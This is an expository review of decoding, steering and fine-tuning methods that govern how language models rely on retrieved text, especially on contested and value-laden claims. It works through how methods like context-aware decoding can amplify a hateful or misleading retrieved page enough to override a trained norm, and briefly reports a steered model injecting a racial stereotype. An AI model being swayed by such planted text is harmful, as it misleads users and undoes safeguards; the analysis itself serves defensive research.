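# Training and Decoding Methods for Calibrated Reliance on Retrieved Text, Applied to Value-Laden Claims

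## Retrieved text, trained-in values and two ways to go wrong

A language model writes text by predicting it piece by piece, using patterns learned from a very large body of writing. Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) also gives the model documents to draw on. When a user asks a question, a search system finds relevant passages, the software adds them to the prompt with the question, and the model answers from both the passages and its training. Lewis, Perez and colleagues named the method in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (2020). The search modes of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude now largely work this way, as Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues observe in *DRAGged into CONFLICTS* (2025).

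Retrieved passages can contradict what the model learned in training. Researchers designed nearly all the methods for handling such contradictions with factual questions in mind, such as when a ship set sail. At least one of the two answers to such a question is wrong, and somebody can find out which. The model also has to respond to questions about how people ought to treat one another, even though there may be nowhere to look up the answer.

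### Writing an answer one token at a time

A model predicts tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each step it scores every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one. A decoding rule then picks a token (the simplest rule takes the most probable one), the program appends it to the answer, and the step repeats. Each probability depends on the question, the retrieved text and the part of the answer written so far. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens.

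*Conflicts in Texts* (Liu and Roth, 2025) gives a simple case of contradiction. A user asks who runs Amazon Web Services (AWS). The retrieved text names Matt Garman, who took over in June 2024, while the model's training points to Andy Jassy. Suppose each name is a single token and, without the document, the model gives Jassy a probability of 0.8 and Garman 0.1 (all probabilities here are invented). The odds of Garman against Jassy, which are Garman's probability divided by Jassy's, are then 1 to 8. With the document in the prompt, the probabilities become 0.3 for Jassy and 0.6 for Garman, and the odds become 2 to 1, so the document has multiplied the odds by 16. Odds are more convenient than probabilities here because they express the text's whole influence as one multiplier, which a decoding method can increase or decrease without changing the model.

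To retrieve passages, Lewis and colleagues cut Wikipedia into 21 million chunks of 100 words. Their search component turned the question and each chunk into a list of numbers, then fetched the chunks whose lists best matched the question's. The model made a prediction from each chunk separately, and the system averaged the predictions, giving more weight to the better matches. It is now more common to paste all the passages into one prompt. With either method, a passage can match the question well and still be false. An out-of-date article about the head of AWS fits the question about as well as a current one.

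### What the model brings from training

A model's trained-in default is the answer it gives with no retrieved text. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company's Claude models should behave, has a related notion of default behaviour, meaning what the model does absent other instructions. A default can come from the original training data. If most web pages named Jassy when the developer collected them, the model will too. A default can also come from the training that developers add afterwards, much of which is meant to shape how the model handles questions of value.

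Such further training is called fine-tuning. The developer collects prompts paired with the answers it wants, then adjusts the model's parameters (the numbers that determine its predictions) in small steps to make those answers more probable. Fine-tuning affects every answer the model writes afterwards, whereas a retrieved document affects only the answers written with that document in the prompt.

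In preference training, people or another model mark which of two answers to the same prompt is better, and the training raises the odds of the better answer relative to the worse. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) calls reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) arguably the most common approach to alignment. In RLHF, the developer typically first fits a separate scoring model to the comparisons, then trains the language model to earn high scores. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the scoring model and raises the odds of the better answer directly, measuring the change against a frozen copy of the original model to limit how far the new version drifts from it.

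When the retrieved text and the trained-in default disagree, researchers call it a knowledge conflict. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) describes the three types that the literature usually distinguishes: the text can contradict the model's training, two retrieved texts can contradict each other, or the training itself can be inconsistent, so that the model answers differently when a user rewords the question. The AWS case is of the first type. Earlier studies of such conflicts had conflicting results. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) compares one study in which models often kept their original answer with another in which they nearly always accepted a fluent text that contradicted it.

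### Three kinds of value-laden claim

A value-laden claim is one about what is right, acceptable or customary, or one that nobody can state without making such a judgment. This definition is broad, and an invented example helps to show how the claims it covers differ.

A user has taken pictures at a birthday party for a friend's daughter and asks a model whether it is all right to post them online. The model's trained-in default is to say yes without much concern, but this time the search system returns three documents.

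One is a survey in which most people said they now expect anyone posting a photograph of a child to get a parent's permission first. This finding is a *reported norm*, a claim that a group approves or disapproves of something. It uses moral vocabulary, but it is a factual claim about what most people in that country expect.

Another is a newspaper column whose writer argues that posting pictures of other people's children is wrong, even with permission, because the child cannot consent. Whether the writer is right is a *contested question*, a question of value on which informed people disagree and no answer is generally accepted. Many thoughtful parents would take each side.

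The last is a web page whose author claims that the children of a certain ethnic group deserve less privacy than others, so nobody needs to ask their parents. This claim conflicts with a *firm norm*, a value judgment that developers have deliberately trained the model to keep. The standard example is the rejection of demeaning claims about social groups. The 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's public description of how it wants its models to behave, listed a rule against hateful content directed at protected groups alongside a default of assuming an objective point of view (reproduced by thezvi in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*). The default is a sensible way to treat the column, but the rule against hateful content is a better fit for the page about the ethnic group.

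Liu and Roth divide conflicting texts into factual conflicts and conflicts of opinion. Their division puts the survey in the first group and both the column and the hateful page in the second, although hardly anyone would want a model to handle those two the same way.

Each claim has to be classified separately, because one document can contain several kinds. The columnist may cite the survey, and the survey report may end with a recommendation to parents. It is also easy to move from one kind to another without noticing. "Most people expect you to ask" is a reported norm, and getting from it to the judgment "You ought to ask" takes at least one more premise, such as that people should generally respect such expectations. A model that reads the first and writes the second has added that premise without telling the user.

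### Credulity and rigidity

Credulity means adopting a claim because it is in the retrieved text, whether or not there is reason to believe it. A credulous model given the column tells the user that posting is wrong, as though the question were settled. Given the hateful page, it advises that these particular parents do not need a phone call. Its answer based on the survey may be right if the survey is sound, but it would have repeated a fabricated survey just as readily, so credulity only shows clearly when the text is bad.

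Rigidity, the opposite failure, is keeping the trained-in default when a text deserves to be followed, or altering the text's content to fit that default when it should be reported accurately. In the simpler case, a model reads a good recent survey and still tells the user that nobody minds. In the other, the model is asked to summarise the column and writes that its author "encourages parents to think about privacy", which is milder than what the author wrote and closer to the default. This is harder to catch, because a user who has not read the column cannot tell that the content was changed. A model can fail this way even with the hateful page, since a researcher who asks what the page contains needs an accurate description, and giving one does not endorse the page's claims.

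Calibrated reliance lies between the two. It means following retrieved text as far as it deserves and no further. *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It* (Du, Wastl and colleagues, 2026) points out that, with statements from users, a model should sometimes accept what is in its prompt as true and sometimes stick to prior knowledge. According to *Task Matters* (2025), the same passage can help or harm depending on whether the task calls for an answer from the passage or from the model's own knowledge. For example, "What does the columnist argue?" calls for much more reliance on the column than "Is it wrong to post the pictures?" Anthropic asks Claude to judge search results, with "appropriate skepticism toward content from low-quality or unreliable websites".

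For factual claims, how much a model should rely on a text depends on accuracy. A researcher can collect many questions on which the text and the trained-in default disagree, look up the right answers, and count how often each is right. If documents like the AWS article are right twice as often as a default of about that strength, the correct odds are 2 to 1 in favour of the document. A model that ends up at 50 to 1 has relied on such documents too much, and one that stays at 1 to 8 has relied on them too little. Researchers can measure calibration in this sense as long as they have a list of right answers.

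Surveys provide an approximate answer key for reported norms. Daryani, Bogen and Daepp (2026), in *Accurate in space, unreliable in time*, check models against the World Values Survey, which has asked people in many countries about topics such as religion, family and tolerance over several decades. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (2026) does the same with a global study of everyday norms. Survey answers go out of date, and some are missing. Daryani and colleagues point out that the missing items in the World Values Survey cluster on politically and morally sensitive questions in authoritarian, religious and post-conflict societies, where an outsider would most want the answers. Still, a claim about what a group believes is either true or false, and better surveys would help establish which.

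Nothing comparable exists for the column. A researcher could find out how many people agree with its author, but that would produce another reported norm and would not advance the argument about consent. The counting procedure requires the rate at which columns of this kind turn out to be *right*, and on a contested question there is no agreed way to determine it. The benchmark by Cattan and colleagues reflects this. It scores answers for correctness only on the 228 of its 458 questions that have a single correct answer. For conflicting opinions, the category that models handled worst, the specified behaviour is instead a neutral summary of the different viewpoints. That is a reasonable requirement, but it is a decision about good conduct, and other people could decide differently.

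For firm norms, the developer's own rules serve as a rough answer key. A tester can check whether the model followed the norm when the hateful page appeared in its prompt. This shows whether the model does what its developer intended, but not whether the developer chose the right norm. That is a moral question with a clear answer for the page about children's privacy, but the answer might be less clear for other norms that a company trains in.

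### Why anyone retrieves norms at all

Keeping value-laden text out of the prompt would avoid these difficulties, but it would leave the model relying on its training. Developers train a model on a fixed dataset, so it has what Anthropic calls a knowledge cutoff, a point after which it has no information of its own. They usually get around this with web search. Without it, a model's knowledge of norms goes out of date just as its knowledge of election results does. The model can't just extend past trends, because trends can reverse. Daryani and colleagues cite several Soviet successor states that moved back toward traditional values after the economic collapse of the early 1990s. They also find that current models' estimates of national values tend to lag several years behind the latest surveys.

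A stale default may also affect users' own values. In a mathematical model by Tomašev and colleagues, a personal assistant acts on a stored picture of its user's values and pulls the user toward that picture. If the picture updates slowly, the user adapts more slowly to a changing society, a risk they call value lock-in. A stale default can also make it harder for a model to follow current norms. OpenAI's October 2026 revision of the Model Spec added a default on following relevant social norms, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), but a model would struggle to do this in 2026 if its picture of those norms dated from 2021.

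Retraining is one remedy. Han, Yeom and Kim (2026), in *IREA*, argue against relying on it because ethical standards are diverse, depend on context and keep evolving, repeated retraining is inefficient, and frequent changes to the parameters may damage a model's general abilities. They propose "normative RAG", in which the system looks up relevant rules of conduct and gives them to the model with the question. The original RAG method also allowed updates without retraining. Lewis and colleagues could update their system's knowledge of world leaders by replacing one edition of Wikipedia with a later one. *From Lookups to Lessons* (2026) notes that retrieval adds storage and makes each answer more expensive to produce. It still costs much less than retraining a large model whenever opinion shifts.

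But retrieval can return the column and the hateful page as well as the survey, and all three match the question about the birthday pictures. Some policy has to determine how far the model follows each one. *Human-inspired Perspectives* (2024), a review of memory in AI systems, describes two possible policies, and the behaviour that Cattan and colleagues expect for conflicting opinions is a third.

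There are three views on what a model should do when retrieved text conflicts with its training. The first is that it should answer from the text. The second is that it should follow the text only as far as the model's confidence and the quality of the source warrant. The third is that it should report the disagreement, tell the user who holds which position, and let the user decide.

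## The view that the retrieved text should prevail: decoding methods

Engineers usually attach a search system to a language model because the model's memory is out of date or incomplete. The documents may contain things that no model could have learned, such as one firm's leave policy or the minutes of last week's meeting. Somebody chose those documents and pays for the search, so an answer from memory defeats the purpose. On this view, if a model reads an article about Matt Garman running Amazon Web Services and still names Andy Jassy as its chief executive, the model has a fault that the engineer should correct.

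Shi, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Trusting Your Evidence*, gave Meta's LLaMA model a document listing Argentina's World Cup wins in 1978, 1986 and 2022, then asked how many times the country had won. The model answered "Two". They attribute the error partly to outdated training data and propose context-aware decoding (CAD), which changes how the program picks each token without changing the model. They aim to override the model's prior knowledge with "reliable and trusted information".

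That phrase contains a condition. An employer that loads its own handbook knows what is in it, but a company that connects a model to the open web has chosen only the search engine, and the pages could come from anyone.

### How context-aware decoding works

For every token of the answer, CAD runs the model twice, once with the question, the retrieved text and the answer so far, and once with the retrieved text left out. The ratio of a token's probability with the text to its probability without it measures how much the text changed that probability. A ratio of 3 means that the text made the token three times as likely, and a ratio of 1 means that it made no difference.

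CAD takes the with-text probability and multiplies it by that ratio, raised to a power *a* that the developer chooses:

score = p(with text) × [p(with text) / p(without text)]^a

Collecting the powers gives the usual form of the rule, where ∝ means "is proportional to":

p(CAD) ∝ p(with text)^(1+a) × p(without text)^(−a)

The scores do not add up to one, so the program divides each by their total. When *a* is 0, the ratio has no effect and decoding is ordinary. When *a* is positive, the rule penalises tokens that the model would have favoured even without the retrieved text.

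The total is the same for every token, so it cancels when we compare two of them. That leaves a simpler rule for odds:

odds(CAD) = odds(with text) × [odds(with text) / odds(without text)]^a

In the AWS example, the article multiplied the odds of Garman against Jassy by 16, which brought them to the calibrated figure of 2 to 1. CAD with *a* = 1 multiplies them by 16 again, which raises them to 32 to 1.

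A program that always prints the most probable token would print "Garman" with or without CAD. CAD changes the program's output only when the text made an answer more probable but not the most probable. If the article had raised the odds of "Garman" against "Jassy" from 1 to 8 to only 1 to 2, ordinary decoding would still print "Jassy". CAD would multiply the odds by four again, to 2 to 1, and print "Garman".

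### Results on factual tests

The gains were large on the models of 2023. Shi and colleagues set *a* to 0.5 for summarising news articles and to 1 for tests of conflicting knowledge. With the 30-billion-parameter LLaMA, the score on FactKB, an automatic check of whether a summary agrees with its article, rose from 76.8 to 87.8. NQ-Swap pairs real search questions with passages in which a random name replaces the correct one, and a model succeeds by giving the replacement. LLaMA's success rate on it rose from 9.6% to 37.7%. MemoTrap tests whether a model can give a familiar proverb an unfamiliar ending when told to, such as "Better late than early", and LLaMA's success rate on it rose from 25.8% to 50.6%.

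Newer models need less help from decoding methods to follow the retrieved text. *Two Views, Two Strengths* (Lee, Park and Lim, 2026) found that six newer models averaged 56.9 on NQ-Swap without special decoding, although its scoring, unlike the 2023 scoring, gives partial credit.

None of the 2023 test items requires a value judgment. The proverbs come closest, but they are scored only on the last word, and an altered proverb such as "better late than early" isn't plausible advice. NQ-Swap also rewards a model for repeating false statements, so a model that always followed the retrieved text would get a perfect score. The test is still defensible as a stand-in for real updates, since a model often can't distinguish a random substitution from a real change.

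In *Enhancing Contextual Understanding in Large Language Models through Contrastive Decoding*, Zhao, Monti and colleagues (2024) argue that retrieved passages can be wrong too, so a model should balance them against what it learned in training rather than always defer to them. They also found that CAD lowered accuracy even when the passages were right. Given passages that contained the correct answers, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 answered 56.1% of one set of search questions correctly with ordinary decoding and only 47.5% with CAD. On a set of trivia questions, its accuracy fell from 76.1% to 31.4%.

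This can happen because the formula raises the score only of words that the passage makes more likely, so an answer on which the passage and the model already agree gets no boost. Suppose a model gives the right answer a probability of 0.9 both with and without the passage, while the passage raises the probability of some stray phrase from 0.001 to 0.05. With *a* = 1, the right answer keeps a score of 0.9, because its ratio is 1. The stray phrase scores 0.05 × 50 = 2.5, so CAD ranks it higher. In one of the real cases Lee and colleagues give, Llama-3.1-8B is asked who plays Zooey in a film and is given a passage that reads "Rashida Jones as Zooey Rice". It answers correctly under ordinary sampling but answers "Zooey Rice" under CAD.

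### The same arithmetic on a contested question

Suppose a parent asks whether it is acceptable to read a fourteen-year-old's private messages, and the search returns an essay by a father who argues that it is. For simplicity, assume the model answers with one word, "acceptable" or "unacceptable". Without the essay, the probability of "acceptable" is 0.30, so its odds are 0.30 / 0.70 = 0.4286. With the essay, the probability is 0.60, so the odds are 0.60 / 0.40 = 1.5.

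With *a* = 1, CAD gives odds of 1.5² / 0.4286 = 5.25, which is a probability of 0.84. Other strengths give these results:

| Strength *a* | Odds of "acceptable" | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| −1 (as if there were no essay) | 0.43 | 0.30 |
| −0.5 | 0.80 | 0.44 |
| 0 (ordinary decoding) | 1.50 | 0.60 |
| 0.5 | 2.81 | 0.74 |
| 1 | 5.25 | 0.84 |
| 2 | 18.4 | 0.95 |

A moderate lean has become a strong one, though the essay hasn't changed. The formula does not account for why the probability moved. The father may have made a good argument about a parent's duties, or he may just have repeated the word "acceptable" eleven times. If either version moves the model from 0.30 to 0.60, the final probability is 0.84.

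The effect is worse when the essay alone does not change the model's answer. Suppose the essay raises the probability of "acceptable" to only 0.45, so the model still favours the answer that reading the messages is unacceptable. CAD with *a* = 1 raises that probability to 0.61, which flips the answer. The method's designers want this behaviour on factual questions because they assume that the model's disagreement with the text comes from outdated knowledge. On a contested question, the disagreement might come from outdated knowledge, the developer's value training, or considerations that the father left out, and CAD discounts all three equally.

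Firm norms are even more exposed. Suppose a model asked whether children of a certain ethnic group deserve less privacy gives "yes" a probability of 0.001, and a hateful page in the prompt raises this to 0.02. Ordinary sampling would then produce "yes" 2% of the time, while CAD with *a* = 1 would produce it 29% of the time. The boost is large because CAD divides by the without-text probability, which the developer worked to make small. These figures are invented too, and a well-trained model might not shift at all, in which case CAD would change nothing. But the norm's protection would then come entirely from the model's resistance to the page, not from the decoding rule.

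The method looks much better when the user wants a report of what a text says. If the parent asks "What does this father argue?", the answer should come from the essay, and CAD counters the model's tendency to stick to its defaults, which would soften his argument. The summarisation results are some evidence that this works, though they come from news articles, not opinion pieces. CAD would also be useful when the retrieved text is a sound, recent survey of what parents do and the model's default is out of date.

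### Longer answers

Real answers to value-laden questions run to several paragraphs, and context-aware decoding (CAD) adjusts the model's probabilities at every token. Accounts of how this affects evaluative wording still rest mostly on reasoning rather than experiments.

Suppose an answer has ten places where the model could choose a harsh word or a mild one, such as "snooping" or "checking", and a retrieved text raises the odds of the harsh word at each place from 1:2 to 1:1. Ordinary sampling with the text would give about five harsh words. CAD with *a* = 1 raises the odds to 2:1 and would give six or seven, so the answer is more slanted than ordinary sampling would make it. This effect won't necessarily grow as the answer gets longer, because the input to the pass without the text also includes the answer so far. Once the answer has a harsh tone, both passes give further harsh words higher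 odds, and the difference between them may shrink.

Hedges are probably at greater risk. Chat models use phrases like "many parents disagree" by default, so these phrases are likely in the pass without the retrieved text. A one-sided essay makes them less likely, and CAD then lowers their probability further. *Steer Model beyond Assistant* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes the same effect in a method that applies CAD's formula to system prompts, the standing instructions a developer gives a model. The method penalises tokens that are more probable under a generic assistant prompt than under the custom one. This is deliberate, since the paper aims to move models away from generic assistant behaviour, but someone with a moral question may be better off with the generic assistant's caution.

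In *Context Steering*, He, Pandey and colleagues (2024) used the same formula to tailor answers to a sentence about the user, and one long answer went wrong. They asked a Llama 2 chat model to explain Newton's second law to "a black person interested in science". At strengths up to 2, the excerpts they print contain a friendly greeting and ordinary physics. At strength 3, the model illustrated the law by calculating the force that a police officer would need to stop the user. This is a single example chosen to make a point, and 3 is a high setting, but it shows that amplification can bring a stereotype into a physics explanation. Above a strength of about 4, the text tends to degenerate into run-together words.

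### The nearest tests on questions of value

No published test of CAD with retrieved text on moral questions appears to exist. A few experiments come near enough to be informative.

He and colleagues also amplified a normative statement, that all people should be treated equally regardless of age. They tested it on questions designed to expose prejudice, such as whether a grandfather or his grandson was uncomfortable using a phone, where the right answer is that nobody can tell. Accuracy rose, and bias fell on most topics. In another test, which asked a model to link words with social groups, stronger amplification made it refuse more often. So the formula can strengthen the influence of a norm as well as a fact. However, developers already train models to avoid such bias, and these experiments did not set a text against a model's values.

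Dong and colleagues did try to move models away from their defaults. In one of their benchmarks, a model is given a statement describing a persona, then answers questions on 32 dimensions, including politics, ethics and attitudes to risk. The score measures how far the model's stance can move in either direction. With a single persona statement, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 scored 0.60 under ordinary decoding, 0.71 with *a* = 1 and 0.73 with *a* = 2. The other four models also improved. This is the best evidence that CAD's arithmetic works on stances and not just on names and dates. But a persona statement instructs the model to take a view, which a retrieved essay doesn't do. The benchmark also counts all movement as success, so it cannot show when a model has moved too far.

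Other work is further from testing these methods on value-laden claims in retrieved text. *PromptCD* (2026) contrasts a prompt that encourages a behaviour with one that discourages it, and measures faithfulness to passages and harmlessness on separate test sets. *Training-Free Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models via Persona Disagreement* (2026) uses moral dilemmas but no retrieved text. It compares its method with country descriptions in the prompt and with a fixed adjustment to the scores of the two possible answers.

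### Separate strengths for the instruction and the passage

Most later work on CAD tries to keep its gains without turning correct answers into wrong ones. Some methods vary *a* with the model's confidence, and these belong to the view that a model should weigh the text. Lee and colleagues instead ask what the comparison pass should leave out.

CAD's without-text pass removes the passage, but it also has to change the instruction, since "answer using the passage" makes no sense when there isn't one. Their method, factorised contrastive decoding (FCD), separates the two changes. It runs the full prompt alongside two altered copies. One copy keeps the passage and reverses the instruction, telling the model to ignore the passage and use its own knowledge. The other keeps the instruction and swaps in an unrelated passage, an idea close to one that Zhao and colleagues had used. Writing ℓ for a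 token's log-probability (the logarithm of its probability) under the full prompt, the score is:

score = ℓ + γ_D × (ℓ − ℓ_D) + γ_E × (ℓ − ℓ_E)

Here ℓ_D comes from the copy with the reversed instruction and ℓ_E from the copy with the unrelated passage. Lee and colleagues set the strength γ to 1.0 for the instruction and 0.5 for the passage. They gave the instruction more because its influence is more concentrated where it is needed, in cases where the passage contradicts the model's memory. Although swapping the passage moved predictions about 22 times as much as reversing the instruction, the instruction's effect fell by 59% when the passage agreed with the model's memory, while the passage's effect fell by only 31%.

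The tests covered six models with between 1.7 and 14 billion parameters. On passages that contradict what the model learned, FCD gained 7.2 points over ordinary sampling and CAD gained 7.8. On ordinary passages, FCD gained 0.8 points and CAD lost 2.1. CAD gave wrong answers to 7.1% of the ordinary-passage questions that sampling had answered correctly, compared with 3.7% for FCD. FCD takes about three times the computation of ordinary sampling. Telling the model to follow the passage over its own knowledge took less computation but added only 3.4 points on NQ-Swap, and FCD added another 6.5 on top of that.

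Every item that Lee and colleagues score calls for a short factual answer or a requested word, and none is normative. They leave long answers to future work. They also warn that a system drawing on sources it does not control should check the passages before using FCD, because the method will follow a false passage.

On the question about the teenager's messages, FCD does much the same as CAD, because it protects answers on which the text and the model agree, and here they disagree. If "acceptable" has a probability of 0.60 under the full prompt, 0.50 with the instruction reversed and 0.30 with an unrelated passage, its odds under FCD are 1.5 × 1.5 × √3.5 = 4.2, a probability of 0.81.

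The separate control over the instruction may be more useful for value-laden text than its designers intended. A developer could write the instruction as "report what the writer argues and attribute it", contrast it with "give the writer's conclusion as your own", and set the passage's amplification to zero. That would strengthen the attribution without increasing the passage's influence on the model's verdict. Nobody seems to have tried this. In a side test, the passages lacked the answer and the instruction asked for the reply "unknown" in such cases. FCD raised the share of "unknown" replies from 44.1% to 50.0%, a small but encouraging sign that a stronger instruction can also make a model hold back.

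### Steering directions inside the network

CAD and FCD adjust a model's output probabilities. Another group of methods changes the model's activations, the long lists of numbers that each layer computes for every token in the prompt. Researchers have found that adding a fixed list of numbers, called a steering direction, to the activations can change the model's behaviour in a predictable way.

Lou, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Which Knowledge Should LLMs Trust?*, built such a direction for knowledge conflicts. They took questions like "What is the capital of France?" and paired each with a version preceded by a false statement, such as that the capital is Lyon. They kept the questions that a model answered correctly without the false statement and wrongly with it. At the layer where the two versions' average activations differed most in direction, they subtracted one average from the other.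 Adding this difference to the activations at the end of the prompt pushes the model towards its memory, and subtracting it pushes the model towards the text. A multiplier sets the strength, and intermediate settings can produce mixed or hesitant answers.

The method worked in both directions on four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. On NQ-Swap, steering towards the text raised the share of answers that matched the passage from 36.7% to 56.0% for Qwen3-8B, but only from 49.4% to 55.5% for Llama-3.1-8B. Steering towards memory raised the share of Gemma-2-9B's answers that matched the original ones from 32.8% to 80.9%. The same steering direction also helped on tasks that were not used to build it. Llama's score rose from 62 to 82 on a retrieval test with deliberately false documents, but only from 23.7 to 25.8 on one with the long, noisy and sometimes stale passages that real searches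 return. When the text and memory did not conflict, steering towards the text could reduce accuracy, which fell to 85.5% on one dataset where the model had answered every question correctly.

Being able to reduce reliance on retrieved text is attractive for value-laden claims, since a developer could reduce it for opinion columns and not for surveys. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) reports that steering can adjust how much context sways a model's moral judgments, so something similar seems possible in ethics. But Lou and colleagues' tests are mainly factual, and they acknowledge that scoring answers by source may miss hedging, partial agreement and answers that combine both sides, which may be the best answers available on a contested question.

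A direction learned from capital cities also seems unlikely to work on norms. In *How Do Language Models Choose Between Context and Memory?*, Shih, Winnicki and Cao (2026) compared prompts that state a false claim firmly ("The grass is definitely purple") with prompts that present it as an unverified rumour. Models followed the firm version more often, and the researchers looked for the direction responsible by swapping activation values between the two kinds of prompt. On questions about what objects are made of, swapping values along a direction learned from those questions closed 57% of the gap between firm claims and rumours, while a direction learned from questions about colours closed 9%.

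The two studies are compatible. Lou and colleagues push activations by an amount they choose, while Shih and colleagues move them only as far as the prompts do, which is a stricter test of what the model normally uses. But colours and materials are both one-word physical facts, much closer to each other than to the ethics of reading a child's messages. A developer who wanted a direction for norms would probably have to learn it from examples about norms. Lou and colleagues' recipe begins by keeping the questions that the model answers correctly, and a developer would need some other way to choose contested questions.

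## The view that the retrieved text should prevail: fine-tuning and supplied norms

Unlike CAD, context-faithfulness fine-tuning changes the model. A developer trains the model on examples in which the supplied text contradicts what it learned earlier, and rewards answers that follow the text. The finished model runs at its normal speed, but the developer can no longer adjust the strength of the effect for each document.

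*Beyond Black-Box Interventions* (2025) explains why the fine-tuning examples need passages that contradict the model's memory. If the model can answer correctly without the passages, training reinforces answering from memory. When the two conflict, only the passage leads to the rewarded answer. Researchers usually create such examples by altering true passages.

### Swapping names in passages

*Faithfulness-QA* (Ju, Wang and Zhang, 2026) automated the alteration. Its program starts from two well-known collections of questions with passages that answer them. It finds the names, places, dates and numbers in a passage and checks whether one of them is the answer. If so, it draws a replacement of the same type and roughly similar length from a bank of 76,953 entities, substitutes it throughout the passage, and records it as the new correct answer. In a passage about Lourdes, for example, "Kiyomori"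 replaces Saint Bernadette Soubirous as the person to whom the Virgin Mary appeared in 1858. Some results are absurd, such as an actor born in "Amritsar, Illinois".

The program produced 99,094 examples from 174,640 questions. A developer could use them for supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model only on the desired answers. Ju and colleagues have not yet trained a model on them, and an earlier experiment suggests that supervised training may not be enough.

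Bi, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Context-DPO*, also swapped names, but they wrote two answers for each altered passage. In one passage, the English footballer Bobby Moore is an American and Željko Komšić is president of the United States. When the question asks for the head of state of Moore's country, Bi and colleagues call the answer "Željko Komšić" faithful and "Charles III" stubborn. They used DPO to train models to prefer faithful answers. On their simplest questions, Qwen2-7B gave the passage's answer 24.0% of the time before training and 74.3% afterwards. Supervised fine-tuning on the faithful answers alone raised the figure only to 24.8%, so most of the gain seems to have come from penalizing stubborn answers.

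DPO's training objective has no built-in point at which the model relies on the text enough. Let R be the odds of the faithful answer against the stubborn one in the model under training, divided by the same odds in the frozen copy. The quantity that training tries to reduce, called the loss, is then:

loss = log(1 + R^−β)

Here β is a positive constant that controls how far the model drifts from the copy. If β is 0.5 (an invented value), the loss is 0.69 when R is 1, 0.22 when R is 16 and 0.12 when R is 64. It keeps falling as R grows because the passage prevails in every pair. If the passage should prevail in only two thirds of the pairs, and the model could not tell which, the average loss would be lowest at R = 4 and would rise as R grew beyond that.

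In *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization*, Sun, Chow and colleagues (2026) similarly mix their pairs, drawing equal numbers from clean questions and from questions with misleading, correct or irrelevant text added. This is a sensible correction for factual questions, where somebody can check which texts are misleading.

### Training on real passages

*SI-FACT* (Fu, 2025) keeps the passages unchanged and varies the answers. For each question, Llama3-8B-Instruct paraphrases the right answer and writes three bad ones. One adds information from outside the passage, one contradicts the passage, and one fails to address the question. For a passage stating that a civilian Humvee appeared in 1992, the bad answers include the year 1989 and a story about a film cameo.

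Fu then trains the model to represent these answers differently inside the network. The program feeds in the passage, the question and an answer, and takes the list of numbers that the last layer computes for the final token. It measures how closely two such lists point in the same direction. Call this similarity s₊ for the right answer and its paraphrase, and s₋ for the right answer and each bad one. The loss is:

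loss = −log [ e^(s₊/τ) / (e^(s₊/τ) + Σ e^(s₋/τ)) ]

The sum covers the three bad answers, and the constant τ controls how sensitive the loss is to differences. Training lowers the loss by moving the paraphrase closer to the right answer and the bad answers further away.

On the ECARE_KRE test, the untrained model's answer agreed with the passage 57.3% of the time. CAD raised this to 69.75% and SI-FACT to 75.97%. On the harder COSE_KRE, SI-FACT beat CAD by only 1.3 points, 54.17% to 52.86%. SI-FACT needed little training data, with performance peaking after about 1,000 examples, and its largest loss on four general tests was 1.9 points. But the passages in both conflict tests are deliberately misleading and contradict common sense, so a higher score means the model accepted more false statements, as on NQ-Swap.

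### Reversing a norm

Name-swapping mostly fails on norms. Ju and colleagues' program discarded 75,546 questions, 64% of them because no named entity matched the answer. Those answers were descriptive phrases, common nouns, or yes or no, and answers about right and wrong usually take the same forms. For example, the answer to "Is it all right to post the pictures?" contains no name to swap.

To create a contradiction, a developer would have to reverse the judgment instead, and the effect of doing so depends on the kind of claim. In the survey about photographs of children, "most people expect you to ask the parents" would become "most people do not expect you to ask". This reversal is much like swapping a name. The new sentence is false, but opinion can change, and a model should be able to accept a survey that reports the change.

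Reversing the newspaper column's position produces a column in favour of posting the pictures, which many thoughtful parents could have written. If training rewards agreement with it, the model learns that the answer to a contested question is whatever the author of the retrieved text thinks.

This method is least suited to firm norms. Altering a passage that says children of every ethnic group deserve equal privacy would produce a hateful one. Preference training would then reward the hateful answer and penalise as "stubborn" the answer that supports equal privacy, which would undo the developer's own value training. A developer could leave such passages out, but a general habit of deferring to text might still affect how the model answers on these norms. Bi and colleagues and Fu tested their trained models on factual, commonsense and reasoning questions, so their results don't show whether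 it would.

SI-FACT's method would carry over better because it needs no reversed passages. If the question is "What does the columnist argue?", the good answer would be an accurate paraphrase, and a bad one could be the softened version, that the columnist "encourages parents to think about privacy". Training on such examples would directly reduce one form of rigidity. But if the question were "Is it wrong to post the pictures?", the same method would train the model to adopt the columnist's view.

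It is also less clear than it was in 2024 that models need to defer more to retrieved text. Bi and colleagues found that newer and larger models tended to resist altered passages more, and GPT-4o gave the altered passage's answer only 12.1% of the time on their simplest questions. *When Context Misleads* (2026) reports that some frontier models are severely susceptible to misleading context, and Gemini 3.5 Flash scored only 13.56% on a test of resisting it. Both results can be right, because the tests differ and the main cause in the 2026 paper's experiments on Qwen3 models was misleading worked examples in the prompt. *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs* (2026) tested 39 models and found that most tended to invent an answer when the text did not contain one. Adding more training examples that always have an answer made this worse.

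### Asking for the writer's opinion

An older method needs no training and fits value-laden text better than the factual questions it was designed for. In *Context-faithful Prompting for Large Language Models*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2023) rewrote the passage as a statement by a man named Bob and added "in Bob's opinion" to the question. They reasoned that people often answer factual questions from memory, since there is usually one right answer, but have to listen to someone to learn their opinion.

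Among GPT-3.5's answers that matched either its memory or an altered passage, 35.2% matched its memory with an ordinary prompt. The share fell to 16.6% when the question ended with "based on the given text" and to 11.0% with the Bob prompt. Combining the Bob prompt with an explicit instruction and worked examples containing false facts lowered it to 3.0%.

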